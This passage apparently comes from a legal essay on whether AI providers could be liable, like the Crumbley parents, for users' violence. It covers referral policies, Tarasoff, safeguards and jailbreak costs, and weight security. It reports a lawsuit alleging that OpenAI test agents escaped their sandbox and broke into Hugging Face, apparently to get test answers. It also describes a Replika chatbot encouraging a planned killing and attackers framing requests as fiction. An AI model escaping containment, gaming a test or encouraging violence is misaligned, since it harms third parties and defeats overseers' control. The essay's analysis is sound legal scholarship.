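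After human review, the argument is closer. A 7% chance that someone is planning to kill is alarming, and a reasonable person takes precautions against much smaller risks. But Michigan's instruction requires that serious injury was the "likely" result, and a defence lawyer would point out that 93% of the users in this group were never going to hurt anyone. The prosecutor's best reply is that 7% is an average. The group might include one user who wrote vaguely about revenge and another who named a school and a date, and the second is far more dangerous. So a prosecutor would need to show what the reviewers read in the account, as well as that it remained in this group after review.

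The certainty a provider needs also depends on the action it plans to take. A 7% chance easily justifies suspending an account, which does little harm to an innocent user. It is less clear that the same chance justifies a police visit, because reporting all 108 users would send officers to 100 people who had planned nothing.

Jurors in a case against an AI provider would see one user's records but not the many similar records of users who did nothing. They would also already know that this user had killed someone. The Crumbleys could not object that jurors lacked this context, because they had one troubled son to watch and no false alarms from other people to sort through.

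In the example, the provider also misses two real planners. One never triggered the filter, so the provider knew nothing about him. The other's messages went to a reviewer who judged them harmless. The second planner's victims would have a plausible negligence claim, but an honest misjudgment falls short of the willful disregard that Michigan's instruction describes.

Outsiders cannot do this calculation for ChatGPT. OpenAI said in October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company did not say how many users or conversations these came from, or how many led to arrests. Without that information, the number of referrals does not show how careful OpenAI's system is.

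### OpenAI's rules for calling the police

In 2025, OpenAI's reviewers could report a user to the police if they decided the person posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. O'Leary's letter says the Tumbler Ridge account did not qualify for a report that June because the company saw no "credible and imminent planning".

The same letter, dated February 26, 2026, describes looser criteria for referring accounts. OpenAI now accepts that a user may be about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental-health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and periodic checks on how sensitive the automated filters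 are.

In April, OpenAI described its full procedure. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss it, ban the user, or pass it on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to rate the risk. OpenAI still tells the police only when the risk is imminent and credible. In October the company also promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, though Rijo notes that it has not committed to any particular statistics.

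The looser criteria require less than Riordan's reasoning does. OpenAI may now report someone without knowing anything about their means, so a referral does not show that the company had the kind of knowledge the Crumbleys had. The company may have made the referral as a precaution.

Plaintiffs may be unable to use O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today to prove negligence, even though it sounds like an admission. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs prove negligence by pointing to safety measures a company took after an injury, because that would discourage companies from improving. But the timing may matter here, since O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had consulted the experts "several months ago", which must mean before the shooting on February 10. If the looser criteria were also in force by then, the plaintiffs could ask why OpenAI did not re-examine the accounts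 it had already banned for violence. O'Leary's letter does not describe any such search.

These referrals are separate from the data OpenAI hands over on request. Under its policy for government requests, OpenAI (2026) discloses user data only in response to valid legal process or in what it believes in good faith is an emergency. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The referral and request figures count different things over different periods, but OpenAI now seems to volunteer information about violence at least as often as governments ask it for users' content.

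### The therapist's duty

No statute required OpenAI to adopt these rules, and the company can change them. The best-known legal duty to act on another person's threats comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the 1976 decision about a therapist's patient who killed Tatiana Tarasoff.

*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts how hospital staff treating Prosenjit Poddar, who later killed Tarasoff, decided that he needed to be confined and told the campus police, orally and in writing. The police found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Her parents sued, and the California Supreme Court held that therapists have a duty to protect a potential victim if they recognised the danger or should have recognised it. California later put the rule into a statute, which lets therapists meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify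 both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states with a mandatory duty and 17 that only permit therapists to disclose threats.

The *Tarasoff* duty is an exception to the rule that people need not protect strangers from someone else's crime, and it arose from the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist takes responsibility for a patient's care, claims some skill in judging his state of mind, and learns of the danger through that work. To extend the duty to a provider, a court would have to find a similar relationship between a company and its users.

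Lior thinks the principle could stretch that far. The provider has special knowledge of a risk, and in a case like Tumbler Ridge it has already done the difficult work of spotting the conversation and having people read it. A duty to protect would also let courts ask whether the company should have intervened, an ordinary negligence question, without first deciding whether software is a defective product. A provider's knowledge is in some ways more like a therapist's than a parent's, because providers and therapists both learn of the danger mainly from what someone tells them.

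The weak point in this argument is the claim that OpenAI has a special relationship with its users. OpenAI has not agreed to treat anyone, and its reviewers never meet the users whose messages they read. The claim would be stronger against a company that markets its chatbot as a companion or counsellor, because such a company invites users to confide the things that reveal the danger.

Lior also argues that the duty might be easier to impose on software companies than on therapists, because the companies owe their users less confidentiality. This is less persuasive, because although a company would break fewer existing rules by reporting a user, the user may have confided as much as a therapist's patient would and may lose as much.

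Violence is also hard to predict. Lior doubts that even trained therapists can predict it reliably, and content reviewers have less training. OpenAI partly addresses this by using outside experts, but experts who read only a transcript have less information than a therapist who sees the patient in person.

*Tarasoff* requires the victim to be reasonably identifiable. In a recent case that fits this requirement well, a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today. OpenAI told the FBI, and police arrested him in May. Because he had threatened a particular woman, officers could visit her, and they found that she had saved screenshots of his harassment. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation.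 If a user writes only about shooting people, there may be nobody to warn and much less for the police to check. Lior notes that courts have differed over how closely the danger must point to a particular victim.

*Tarasoff* is of limited help to a prosecutor. It is a rule about civil damages, and it covers dangers that a therapist should have recognised but did not, whereas Michigan's gross negligence test requires that the defendant actually knew of the danger. The facts of *Tarasoff* also show that a call to the police may achieve nothing.

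### The privacy objection

A therapist sees a limited number of patients, while AI companies hold the private conversations of many millions of people, including questions about their health, marriages and legal troubles. Lior warns that a broad duty could push companies into surveillance and let governments collect what the companies find. Such a duty might even raise a problem under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, if it in effect made companies search on the government's behalf.

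A mistaken report can harm the person it names. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer accused of telling ChatGPT over two months that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. If he is guilty, the report may have saved a child. His lawyer denies the accusation and complains that OpenAI supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

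The Florida man's file also contained only his side of the conversation. Without the chatbot's replies, police have more trouble telling a confession from fiction or a role-playing game, and they can't see whether the chatbot encouraged the user. A provider that reports someone could reduce both problems by sending the whole conversation, but this would further reduce the user's privacy.

Some users with violent thoughts might also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expected the police to visit as a result. The law professor Eric Goldman told NPR that overly strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to people who need them. These concerns matter only if confiding in a chatbot helps such people, and the lawsuits over ChatGPT's encouragement allege the opposite.

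Lior would keep the duty narrow. Company staff could read only conversations flagged by a classifier, and companies would have to act only on the serious cases among those. *Closing the Reporting Gap (2026)*, a law journal proposal, would require providers to report clear threats and send borderline cases to an independent body of experts. This would take the hardest decisions away from companies with a commercial interest in the outcome, but people outside the company would then read users' conversations.

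### The reward for not looking

If liability depends on what a provider knows, a provider may be safest knowing less. In the invented example, a provider that switched off its filter would still have ten dangerous users, but without flags or reviewers' notes it would have no specific knowledge of anyone. A provider that ran the filter would have 108 files, and if one of those users killed someone, his file would probably be the most damaging evidence at the trial.

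Lior acknowledges this incentive but expects courts to reject wilful blindness as an excuse because the risk of serious harm is so clear. Criminal law sometimes treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law, the US Supreme Court said that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

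That doctrine would apply to a manager who heard that a banned user was probably back and told the staff not to check. It applies much less well to a provider that never monitored any of its users. Such a provider has a general belief that some user is planning violence, but no suspicion about a particular user that it is refusing to confirm. It might also have a respectable reason for not looking, such as having promised its customers privacy.

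A better reply is to make providers liable for what they should have known. *Tarasoff* already does this for therapists, and ordinary civil negligence works the same way. Under that standard, switching off the filter would not protect a company, because plaintiffs could argue that a reasonable provider would have kept it on. They could cite common practice, since Lior says most generative AI platforms already have systems that flag dangerous conversations. But this reply belongs to civil law, and a Michigan prosecutor must still prove actual knowledge. The incentive not to look is therefore strongest under the test used to convict the parents.

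A law that required providers to report threats would not by itself remove the incentive to avoid looking for them. Tim Marple, who used to work on detecting threats at OpenAI, told NPR that mandatory reporting is needed, but a company that never looks has nothing to report. US law on child sexual abuse material has the same gap, since providers must report the material when they learn of it but have no duty to search for it. Yet OpenAI alone made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, which suggests that companies will often look even when the law doesn't require it. The comparison is imperfect because software can match a known image against a database with very few errors. No comparably accurate method exists for detecting a plan to kill someone, so a law requiring providers to look for such plans would also have to set how many false alarms they may raise.

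## What a provider can control and a parent cannot

The second part of Michigan's test of gross negligence concerns the defendant's ability to avoid the harm. The Crumbleys could have prevented the Oxford shooting by controlling the instrument (locking up the pistol) or the person (taking their son home from school).

Parents can lock up a gun, but they can't change how it works or stop it from firing once someone has taken it. When James Crumbley found that the pistol was missing, he could only call 911. Parents have far more control over a child who lives with them. They can search his backpack, keep him at home or take him to a doctor without his consent.

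An AI provider is in almost the opposite position from a parent. It decides how a hosted model behaves, can check every request, and can cut a user off between messages. But it has no authority over the user, who keeps his guns and his freedom of movement after the company closes his account.

How much harm a provider can prevent therefore depends on how much of the harm its system does. If someone is using an AI agent to break into a network, stopping the agent stops the break-in, at least until he finds another tool. If he is planning a shooting with a chatbot's advice, stopping the chatbot ends the advice, but he still has the gun. OpenAI could not have taken a gun from the Tumbler Ridge shooter, however thoroughly it had banned her. The police might have been able to, which is why the plaintiffs there emphasize that OpenAI did not call the police.

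### The controls on a hosted model

In the 2026 law review article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan calls the safeguards on hosted models "decidedly imperfect" but thinks they still give substantial protection. These safeguards vary considerably in what they can stop and how much they inconvenience other users.

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests. This training is part of the model itself, so it is the only safeguard that remains when someone downloads the model's files. It works best against people who say plainly what they want. Others present a harmful request as fiction or claim to be doing an authorised safety test, as the group that used Claude for espionage did. The training may also become less effective over a long conversation. Training a model to refuse more requests makes it less useful to people with good reasons to ask.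 Ramakrishnan gives the example of a provider that trains a model not to help anyone cause a pandemic, which unavoidably makes it worse at legitimate biological research. Some requests, such as asking when a student union is busy, are too ordinary for any sensible provider to train a model to refuse.

Filters are separate programs that check what users type and what the model writes. Checking every message thoroughly takes a lot of computing, so the production system that Anthropic describes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) has two stages, a light check of signals inside the model, backed by a more thorough check. Anthropic compared four designs on how hard they were to break, how much computing they needed and how often they refused real users. The production system did best on the first two, and Anthropic called its refusal rate acceptable. Making any filter stricter stops more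 attackers but also turns away more people who meant no harm.

Filters differ widely between companies. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. But even safeguards that held may be breakable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body quoted by Ramakrishnan, reported in December 2025 that the best safeguards took longer to defeat than before but that it had found weaknesses in every system it tested.

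Michigan's test requires only ordinary care, so how a provider's safeguards compare with those of other companies matters more to a court than whether they are perfect. A provider whose safeguards can be broken for $300 can't easily argue that nothing better was possible when two competitors had something better on the market. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use. If companies come to follow a standard like that, ignoring it could weaken a provider's defence in a civil case. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts treat a failure to meet industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

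Lawyers should still be careful with percentages from safety tests. Testers usually have another AI model grade the answers, and *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that on two sets of prompts, the choice of grader changed the share of requests that a model did not refuse by 18 to 23 percentage points. Choosing a different benchmark changed it by about 15 points. Honest experts hired by a provider and a plaintiff could therefore report very different failure rates for the same model. A low failure rate also means little by itself, because a model that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tries to address this by scoring models both on refusing harmful requests, including disguised ones, and on answering harmless ones.

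FAR.AI's test is also of limited use here because it did not cover shootings. A request for help with a chemical weapon is suspicious from almost anyone, but a person planning a shooting can ask mostly ordinary questions. A filter that is excellent at blocking chemical weapons requests might therefore have blocked none of the questions in the Florida case.

Providers can also check who their users are, by requiring proof of age or reserving risky abilities for people who prove that they work in a relevant profession. This helps with requests that are reasonable from a security researcher but alarming from a stranger. Identity checks might also have made it harder for the Tumbler Ridge shooter to return after being banned, since that would have required using someone else's identity. But they don't reveal what a user intends. The Tumbler Ridge shooter was 18 and the accused Florida student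 was 20, so both could have passed an age check. The checks would also burden everyone else, who would have to show identification before asking about a rash or a divorce.

A provider can use logs to notice a pattern across many requests that each look harmless. This helps only if reviewers read the logs in time, which depends on the staff and the filters. The extra safety also means less privacy for users.

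A provider can suspend an account quickly and with little effort, but the suspension is easy to get around. The user can try to open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, or go to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

The most drastic step a provider can take is to withdraw a model or never release it to the public. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic had decided one of its models was too dangerous for general release. More often, a provider will retrain a faulty model and replace it for every user at once, which no gun maker can do with pistols already in people's homes. Neither step requires the provider to identify a dangerous user. If GPT-4o reinforced violent thoughts, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege, and OpenAI knew it, the company could have changed or replaced the model without knowing about the shooter. A Michigan prosecutor would then have to convince a court that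 general knowledge of a faulty model is enough, which the parents' cases do not establish.

### Continuing control, and what it does not include

A provider that hosts its AI system supplies it again with every reply and could refuse each time, up to the last message before an attack. A parent has no such control once a gun has left the house. In the Florida case, ChatGPT was answering questions on computers under OpenAI's control hours before the shooting.

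This makes a gun shop a poor comparison for a chatbot company. A better one is a shooting range that rents out pistols. The range keeps its guns on the premises, its staff can watch each customer, and they can take a pistol back from someone who frightens them. Most people would expect them to do so, even though they are not the customer's parents. (The comparison breaks down in one respect, because a chatbot's user takes the answers home.)

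Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally stop holding a manufacturer strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for a dangerous object once it has left the manufacturer's control. A hosted model, however, stays under the provider's control. A court also might not need to find a special relationship between the provider and its users to impose a duty. In *Ross v Glaser*, the father had a duty because he handed his adult son the gun, and that duty did not depend on his authority over his son. A plaintiff could argue that a provider similarly hands something over each time its model replies. OpenAI would answer that a chatbot's reply is not a loaded gun, which is plainly right for most replies.

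Other differences favour the provider. Most of its users are adults, and it has no right to search or detain any of them. The Crumbleys could have ended the danger by agreeing when the school counsellor asked them to get their son treated that day. The most a provider can do about a dangerous user himself is tell someone else, such as the police.

A large provider also has far more people to watch than any parent does, but that is a weaker excuse for lacking automated filters than for lacking careful human review. Once a company has built a good filter, it can run it on everyone's messages, so the cost per user may be small. But a reviewer with a queue of flagged conversations can't give each one as much thought as an attentive parent can give a single worrying drawing.

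Providers' precautions burden innocent people in a way that a gun lock does not, and I think many defence lawyers would agree that this is the difference that helps providers most.

James Crumbley could have secured the pistol with one of the locks that came with it, at no extra cost, and still taken it to the range whenever he liked, because he would have had the key. An AI provider's filter cannot distinguish a locksmith from a burglar who types the same question, so the provider has to answer both or refuse both unless it has checked who they are. A jury that had no difficulty convicting a father who left a free lock in its packaging might hesitate to find against a company that declined to make its product worse for millions of people.

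### Four ways to supply a model

A company has the controls described so far when it runs its own model and deals directly with the user. Providers also supply models in other ways, and thieves sometimes steal them.

| Situation | What the provider can still do | Who else can act | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | Retrain, filter, log, suspend the user, withdraw the model | No other company | A range that rents out guns |
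| Builder's product on the provider's interface | Much the same, but it may be able to suspend only the builder | The builder | A firm that supplies guns to someone else's range |
| Open-weight release | Almost nothing after release | Whoever runs the model | Giving guns away to all comers |
| Stolen model files | Almost nothing after the theft | The police | An unlocked gun |

When a builder puts a provider's model into its own product, the provider can still filter requests and revoke the builder's access. Suppose one of a tutoring app's 50,000 pupils starts asking how to hurt his classmates. If the provider cannot tell which pupil sent which request, it can only refuse particular requests, warn the builder, or cut off all 50,000 pupils. The builder can suspend the one pupil but may never look at the conversation. Michigan's test requires the same defendant to have known of the danger and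 been able to avert it, so a prosecutor might find that neither company meets it. A provider could reduce this problem by requiring builders to attach a code to each user's requests, so that it could tell the builder which user to look at.

Many providers also let business customers train a version of the model on their own data, and Ramakrishnan warns that this can strip out safeguards. The provider can intervene because the altered version still runs through its interface, but only if it has the staff and tools to notice the problem.

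Before an open-weight release, the provider can test the model, train it to refuse, and decide whether to publish it at all. After release, anyone with modest technical skill can train the refusals away. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive this, but Ramakrishnan says they have not succeeded and may never succeed. For now, the safety training in a downloaded model resembles the trigger lock in the Crumbleys' gun case, which came with the product but worked only if the owner chose to use it. Testing before release is also limited, because people often discover what a model can do only after it is released.

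Publishing a model's weights is more like a sale than like poor storage, because the company intends to part with them. It is closer still to a giveaway, because there is normally no price and no point at which the company could turn away a suspicious customer. The Michigan decisions that fit best are therefore those about suppliers who knew nothing alarming about the buyer, such as the retailer that sold ammunition to an unthreatening customer, and the suppliers won those cases.

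An open-weight provider has a further advantage under the gross negligence test because it never has specific knowledge of a danger and the ability to act on it at the same time. Before release, it can prevent any misuse by withholding the files, but it doesn't yet know who will misuse them. Once a particular person looks dangerous, it can no longer do anything about his copy. The Crumbleys, by contrast, had both the knowledge and the ability on the morning of the shooting, and a hosted provider can have both whenever a reviewer reads an alarming conversation.

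This could reward the riskier choice. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about proof. A hosted service can keep logs showing that a criminal used its model, but the victims of someone who used a downloaded copy may never find out which model he had. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to publish its weights. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly corrects for this, because a jury can find that releasing a dangerous model without good reason is careless in itself. But there are often good reasons, since outside researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, such as studying how models operate internally. Ramakrishnan is also much less sure that a developer should pay for harm done after someone else removed its safeguards.

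### Stolen files and the unlocked gun

A model's weights are computer files, and anyone who copies them gets the model without the filters, logs and account checks around it. Weight security means keeping those files from being copied. A company can encrypt them, limit which employees can access them, and watch for large transfers out of its systems. Some companies also take physical precautions. Ramakrishnan quotes a news report of OpenAI staff arriving at Los Alamos National Laboratory with armed guards, carrying the weights of its o3 model in locked metal briefcases.

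Securing model weights is the nearest literal counterpart of storing a gun. The company means to keep the weights, can secure them without making its chatbot worse for customers, and fails by letting someone take them. Theft of weights is harder to notice than theft of a gun because the thief leaves the original in place, whereas James Crumbley could see that his pistol was gone.

Florida's Supreme Court recognised a similar duty in *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a civil case that Ramakrishnan discusses. It held that someone who possesses anthrax has a duty to take care that no one else steals it and kills with it. Ramakrishnan adds that courts sometimes excuse defendants from guarding against other people's crimes, but often refuse to when the criminal stole something dangerous from the defendant and the harm was severe and easy to foresee.

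In the anthrax case, the duty did not depend on knowing who the thief would be. Anthrax is so dangerous that its owner should secure it against everyone. A plaintiff could make the same argument about a model capable of serious cyberattacks, and general knowledge that someone might misuse it would then be enough for a civil claim. The argument would be much harder to make about a small model that is mainly useful for homework.

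Of the situations considered here, a prosecutor using Michigan's test would find the closest match to the Oxford facts in a company that ignores a warning about an employee. Suppose a manager hears that an engineer has talked about using the company's unreleased model to attack a hospital, and leaves the engineer's access to the files unchanged. The manager has been warned about a particular person who can already reach the model, much as the Crumbleys' son could reach the gun. A foreign intelligence service that breaks into the company's network is a poor match, because the company does not know the thief and ordinary care might not have kept him out.

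It also differs from the current lawsuits. The Florida and Tumbler Ridge shooters had ordinary access to a hosted chatbot that OpenAI wanted people to use, so they didn't have to steal anything.

### The AI agent as the child

In the comparison so far, the AI system has been the gun and the user has been the child. Some people may find it more natural to treat an AI agent as the child and the provider as the parent. A provider has much more control over its agents than any parent has over a teenager, because it shapes their behaviour in training, can record everything they do, and can switch them off.

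California's lawsuit against OpenAI looks at first like a case of this kind. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be after the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

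Much of what Bonta alleges resembles what the Oxford jurors heard. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, with too little supervision, in an environment with known types of weaknesses. He alleges that the company deliberately omits or removes safeguards during testing, that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. According to Xinhua, the complaint puts the number OpenAI had publicly disclosed at 27.

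*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He added that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. OpenAI may look less unusual because other laboratories have the same problem, but that also makes the danger easier to foresee.

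The suit, however, concerns a different wrong from user misuse, because no customer asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Van der Merwe and colleagues separate three ways a developer might cause harm: careless development, misbehaviour by a released model, and intentional misuse by a bad actor. Their hypothetical example of careless development, written two years before the attack, is a computer worm that researchers prompt a model to create and that escapes the company's test environment. The Hugging Face attack is close to that example, while the Tumbler Ridge and Florida shootings fall under intentional misuse.

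The hardest legal question in the parents' cases was whether they should answer for another person's deliberate crime. The California case does not raise that question, because OpenAI's agents are not people. Software has no legal status of its own, and *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) compares it to an animal, whose victims sue its owner or keeper because they cannot sue the animal. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a recent California statute, AB 316, also stops anyone who developed or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence. OpenAI therefore cannot blame its agents as the Crumbleys blamed their son, who was himself guilty of murder, and the agents are probably better compared to an escaped animal than to a child.

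California also seeks different remedies. Its civil suit rests on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta wants court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. A court could grant all of this without deciding whether OpenAI is liable when a user kills someone. Boone reports that at least eight other states have brought separate suits, and these come closer to that question because they allege, among other things, that ChatGPT coached people to hurt or kill others.

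The child comparison has a further problem once a model has been downloaded. Ramakrishnan considers holding developers liable for a model's acts as employers are for their employees' acts, but argues that this cannot work for downloaded models because they no longer act on the developer's behalf. He likens such a model to a young person who gets job training from a charity and later does wrong while working for someone else.

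Some future cases will involve both kinds of wrong. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the approach to Davos but not the payment. Yao proposes that courts read the log of such an exchange to find where the agent departed from the user's request. The same method would work in a case where the user is a criminal. If he tells an agent to break into one company and it also breaks into a hospital that he never mentioned, the first intrusion is misuse, and the parents' cases have some bearing on it. The second looks more like the attack on Hugging Face, and the provider would have more trouble blaming the user for it.

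## Whether a company can be convicted of gross negligence

The third part of Michigan's test is that the defendant failed to take ordinary care when the danger must have been apparent to an ordinary mind. Jurors could judge this for Jennifer Crumbley from her messages and what she did next. A company has no mind, so a prosecutor must first show whose knowledge and whose failures count as the company's.

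### How a company commits a crime

In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway company whose managers had paid illegal rebates. Federal courts have since settled on the rule that a company is guilty of a crime an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This applies even if the employee is junior and broke company policy.

Many states make it harder to convict a company of a serious crime. They follow the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the Code, a company is guilty of a crime like manslaughter only if its board or a senior manager took part in the crime or recklessly tolerated it. A reviewer who carelessly closed an alarming file would not make the company guilty under that rule. The OpenAI leaders who reportedly decided against calling the police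 about the Tumbler Ridge account are probably senior enough, though a prosecutor would still have to show that their decision was criminal.

Prosecutors have sometimes tried to convict a company when no single employee was guilty, by adding together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that a bank knows the sum of what its employees know. The court was concerned that a company could otherwise escape conviction by dividing up its work. Other courts have resisted the idea, and in 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government prove a contractor's knowledge this way in a civil fraud case. In Canada, where the Tumbler Ridge deaths happened, the Criminal Code similarly lets a court combine the conduct of several employees in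 a negligence case, provided that senior officers also departed markedly from reasonable care.

Suppose one employee reads a user's plan to attack his workplace, and another handles a billing complaint in which the same user mentions his new rifle. Together they know about the intent and the means, as the Crumbleys did, but neither employee knows about both. If a court added their knowledge together, it would convict the company of disregarding a danger that nobody in it had fully seen. A jury could fairly blame the company for having no way to connect what the two employees knew, but that sounds more like ordinary negligence. In the Florida case, combining employees' knowledge would help prosecutors only if somebody at OpenAI had read the accused student's messages before the shooting, and no public evidence suggests that anyone had.

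### Ford and PG&E

Ford was acquitted in the best-known corporate homicide trial in the United States. In August 1978, a van hit the back of a Ford Pinto on an Indiana highway. The Pinto caught fire and three teenage girls died. Prosecutors charged Ford with three counts of reckless homicide, arguing that it knew the fuel tank was dangerously placed.

However, the relevant part of Indiana's law had taken effect only that July. The judge therefore limited the charge to Ford's failure to warn owners or repair the car in the roughly six weeks before the crash, and he kept most of Ford's internal documents from the jury. Ford had already announced a recall in June. Its lawyers argued that the company had moved as fast as it could, and that no comparable small car would have withstood the impact. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980.

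Forty years later, the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire, which destroyed much of the town of Paradise in November 2018. Its chief executive, Bill Johnson, entered the pleas for the company one by one, according to WGCU (2020). The fire started when a worn hook on a transmission line failed.

The local prosecutor's report on the fire describes a failure that no single employee committed. The Utility Reform Network (2020), a consumer group that opposed PG&E's request for a safety certificate, quotes it at length. The wear on the hook should have been visible to scores of employees over at least 50 years, but none recorded it. One division looked after the towers and another the lines, and each assumed the hooks were the other's job.

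PG&E's position was much weaker than Ford's. Its neglect had lasted for decades, whereas the Indiana jury had to find that Ford had failed grossly within a few weeks, during a recall. A federal jury had also convicted PG&E over its inspections and record-keeping after a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno in 2010, so it could hardly present the hook as an isolated lapse. PG&E was also in bankruptcy and wanted to settle its fire liabilities, so the manslaughter charges never went to a jury.

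The PG&E case helps a prosecutor of an AI provider in a way that the parents' cases do not. PG&E did not know which hook would break or who would die. It had general knowledge that old lines in dry country can start fires, and it pleaded guilty to manslaughter on that basis. California's definition of criminal negligence, as the prosecutor's report gives it, compares the company's conduct with that of "an ordinarily careful person" and does not mention knowledge of a particular threat. (PG&E also admitted recklessly causing a fire, which does require awareness of the risk.)

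But PG&E's guilty plea does not bind other courts, and no one committed a deliberate crime between the company's conduct and the deaths in either its case or Ford's. These prosecutions show that a company can be charged with homicide over its own equipment, but they do not settle whether it can be charged over what a customer chose to do.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

In early April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a general inquiry into OpenAI that would also cover self-harm and international data practices (WFSU, 2026). On April 21, he opened a criminal investigation into the Florida State shooting, according to *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026). Prosecutors had already made an initial review of the accused student's chat logs.

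Prosecutors gave OpenAI until May 1 to respond to subpoenas, according to FOX 13's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. The Florida Attorney General's Office published the list of demands. It asks for the names of executives and staff, and for OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats to harm others or themselves and on cooperation with the police. OpenAI had to supply every version of any policy that changed in that period, with the dates of the changes. Prosecutors also asked for the company's public statements about the shooting.

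The published list does not include emails, safety-test results or records of internal disagreements. Prosecutors could use the policies to learn what OpenAI had instructed its staff to do, and the staff lists to decide whom to question. But they would need the warning itself to prove that someone disregarded it, so they would probably have to demand more records to build a serious case.

Rohrer (2026) reported in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* that the investigation was still under way on September 8. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged OpenAI or anyone who works there since then.

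### Aiding a killing and causing one by negligence

Uthmeier's stated theory is that ChatGPT aided the gunman. Florida treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as a principal, as guilty as the person who carried it out. But to convict a helper, a prosecutor generally has to prove that the helper meant the crime to happen.

Sheppard illustrates the problem with *People v. Lauria*, a California case from 1967. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, but he charged them nothing extra and gave them no special help. The court held that his knowledge alone did not make him part of their crimes. The comparison is slightly too favourable to OpenAI, because prostitution was a misdemeanour and the court suggested that a supplier's knowledge might count for more when the crime is a serious felony. Even so, a provider that has not read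 a user's messages knows less than Lauria, who knew which customers were breaking the law.

English law also requires intention. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who was caught in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow in 2021. Chail had told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he meant to kill the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." The sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason Chail acted. Krook thinks a person who wrote the chatbot's replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But the chatbot had no intention that a court could recognise, and nothing suggests that anyone at the company shared Chail's intention.

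Manslaughter avoids this difficulty. Florida's manslaughter statute makes killing by "culpable negligence" a second-degree felony (Florida Senate, *2025 Florida Statutes*, 2025). The law-firm guide *Culpable Negligence in Florida* defines the term as utter disregard for the safety of others, or a conscious course of conduct that the defendant knew or reasonably should have known was "likely to cause death or great bodily harm". The words "should have known" make culpable negligence slightly easier to prove than Michigan's version, which requires actual knowledge of a danger.

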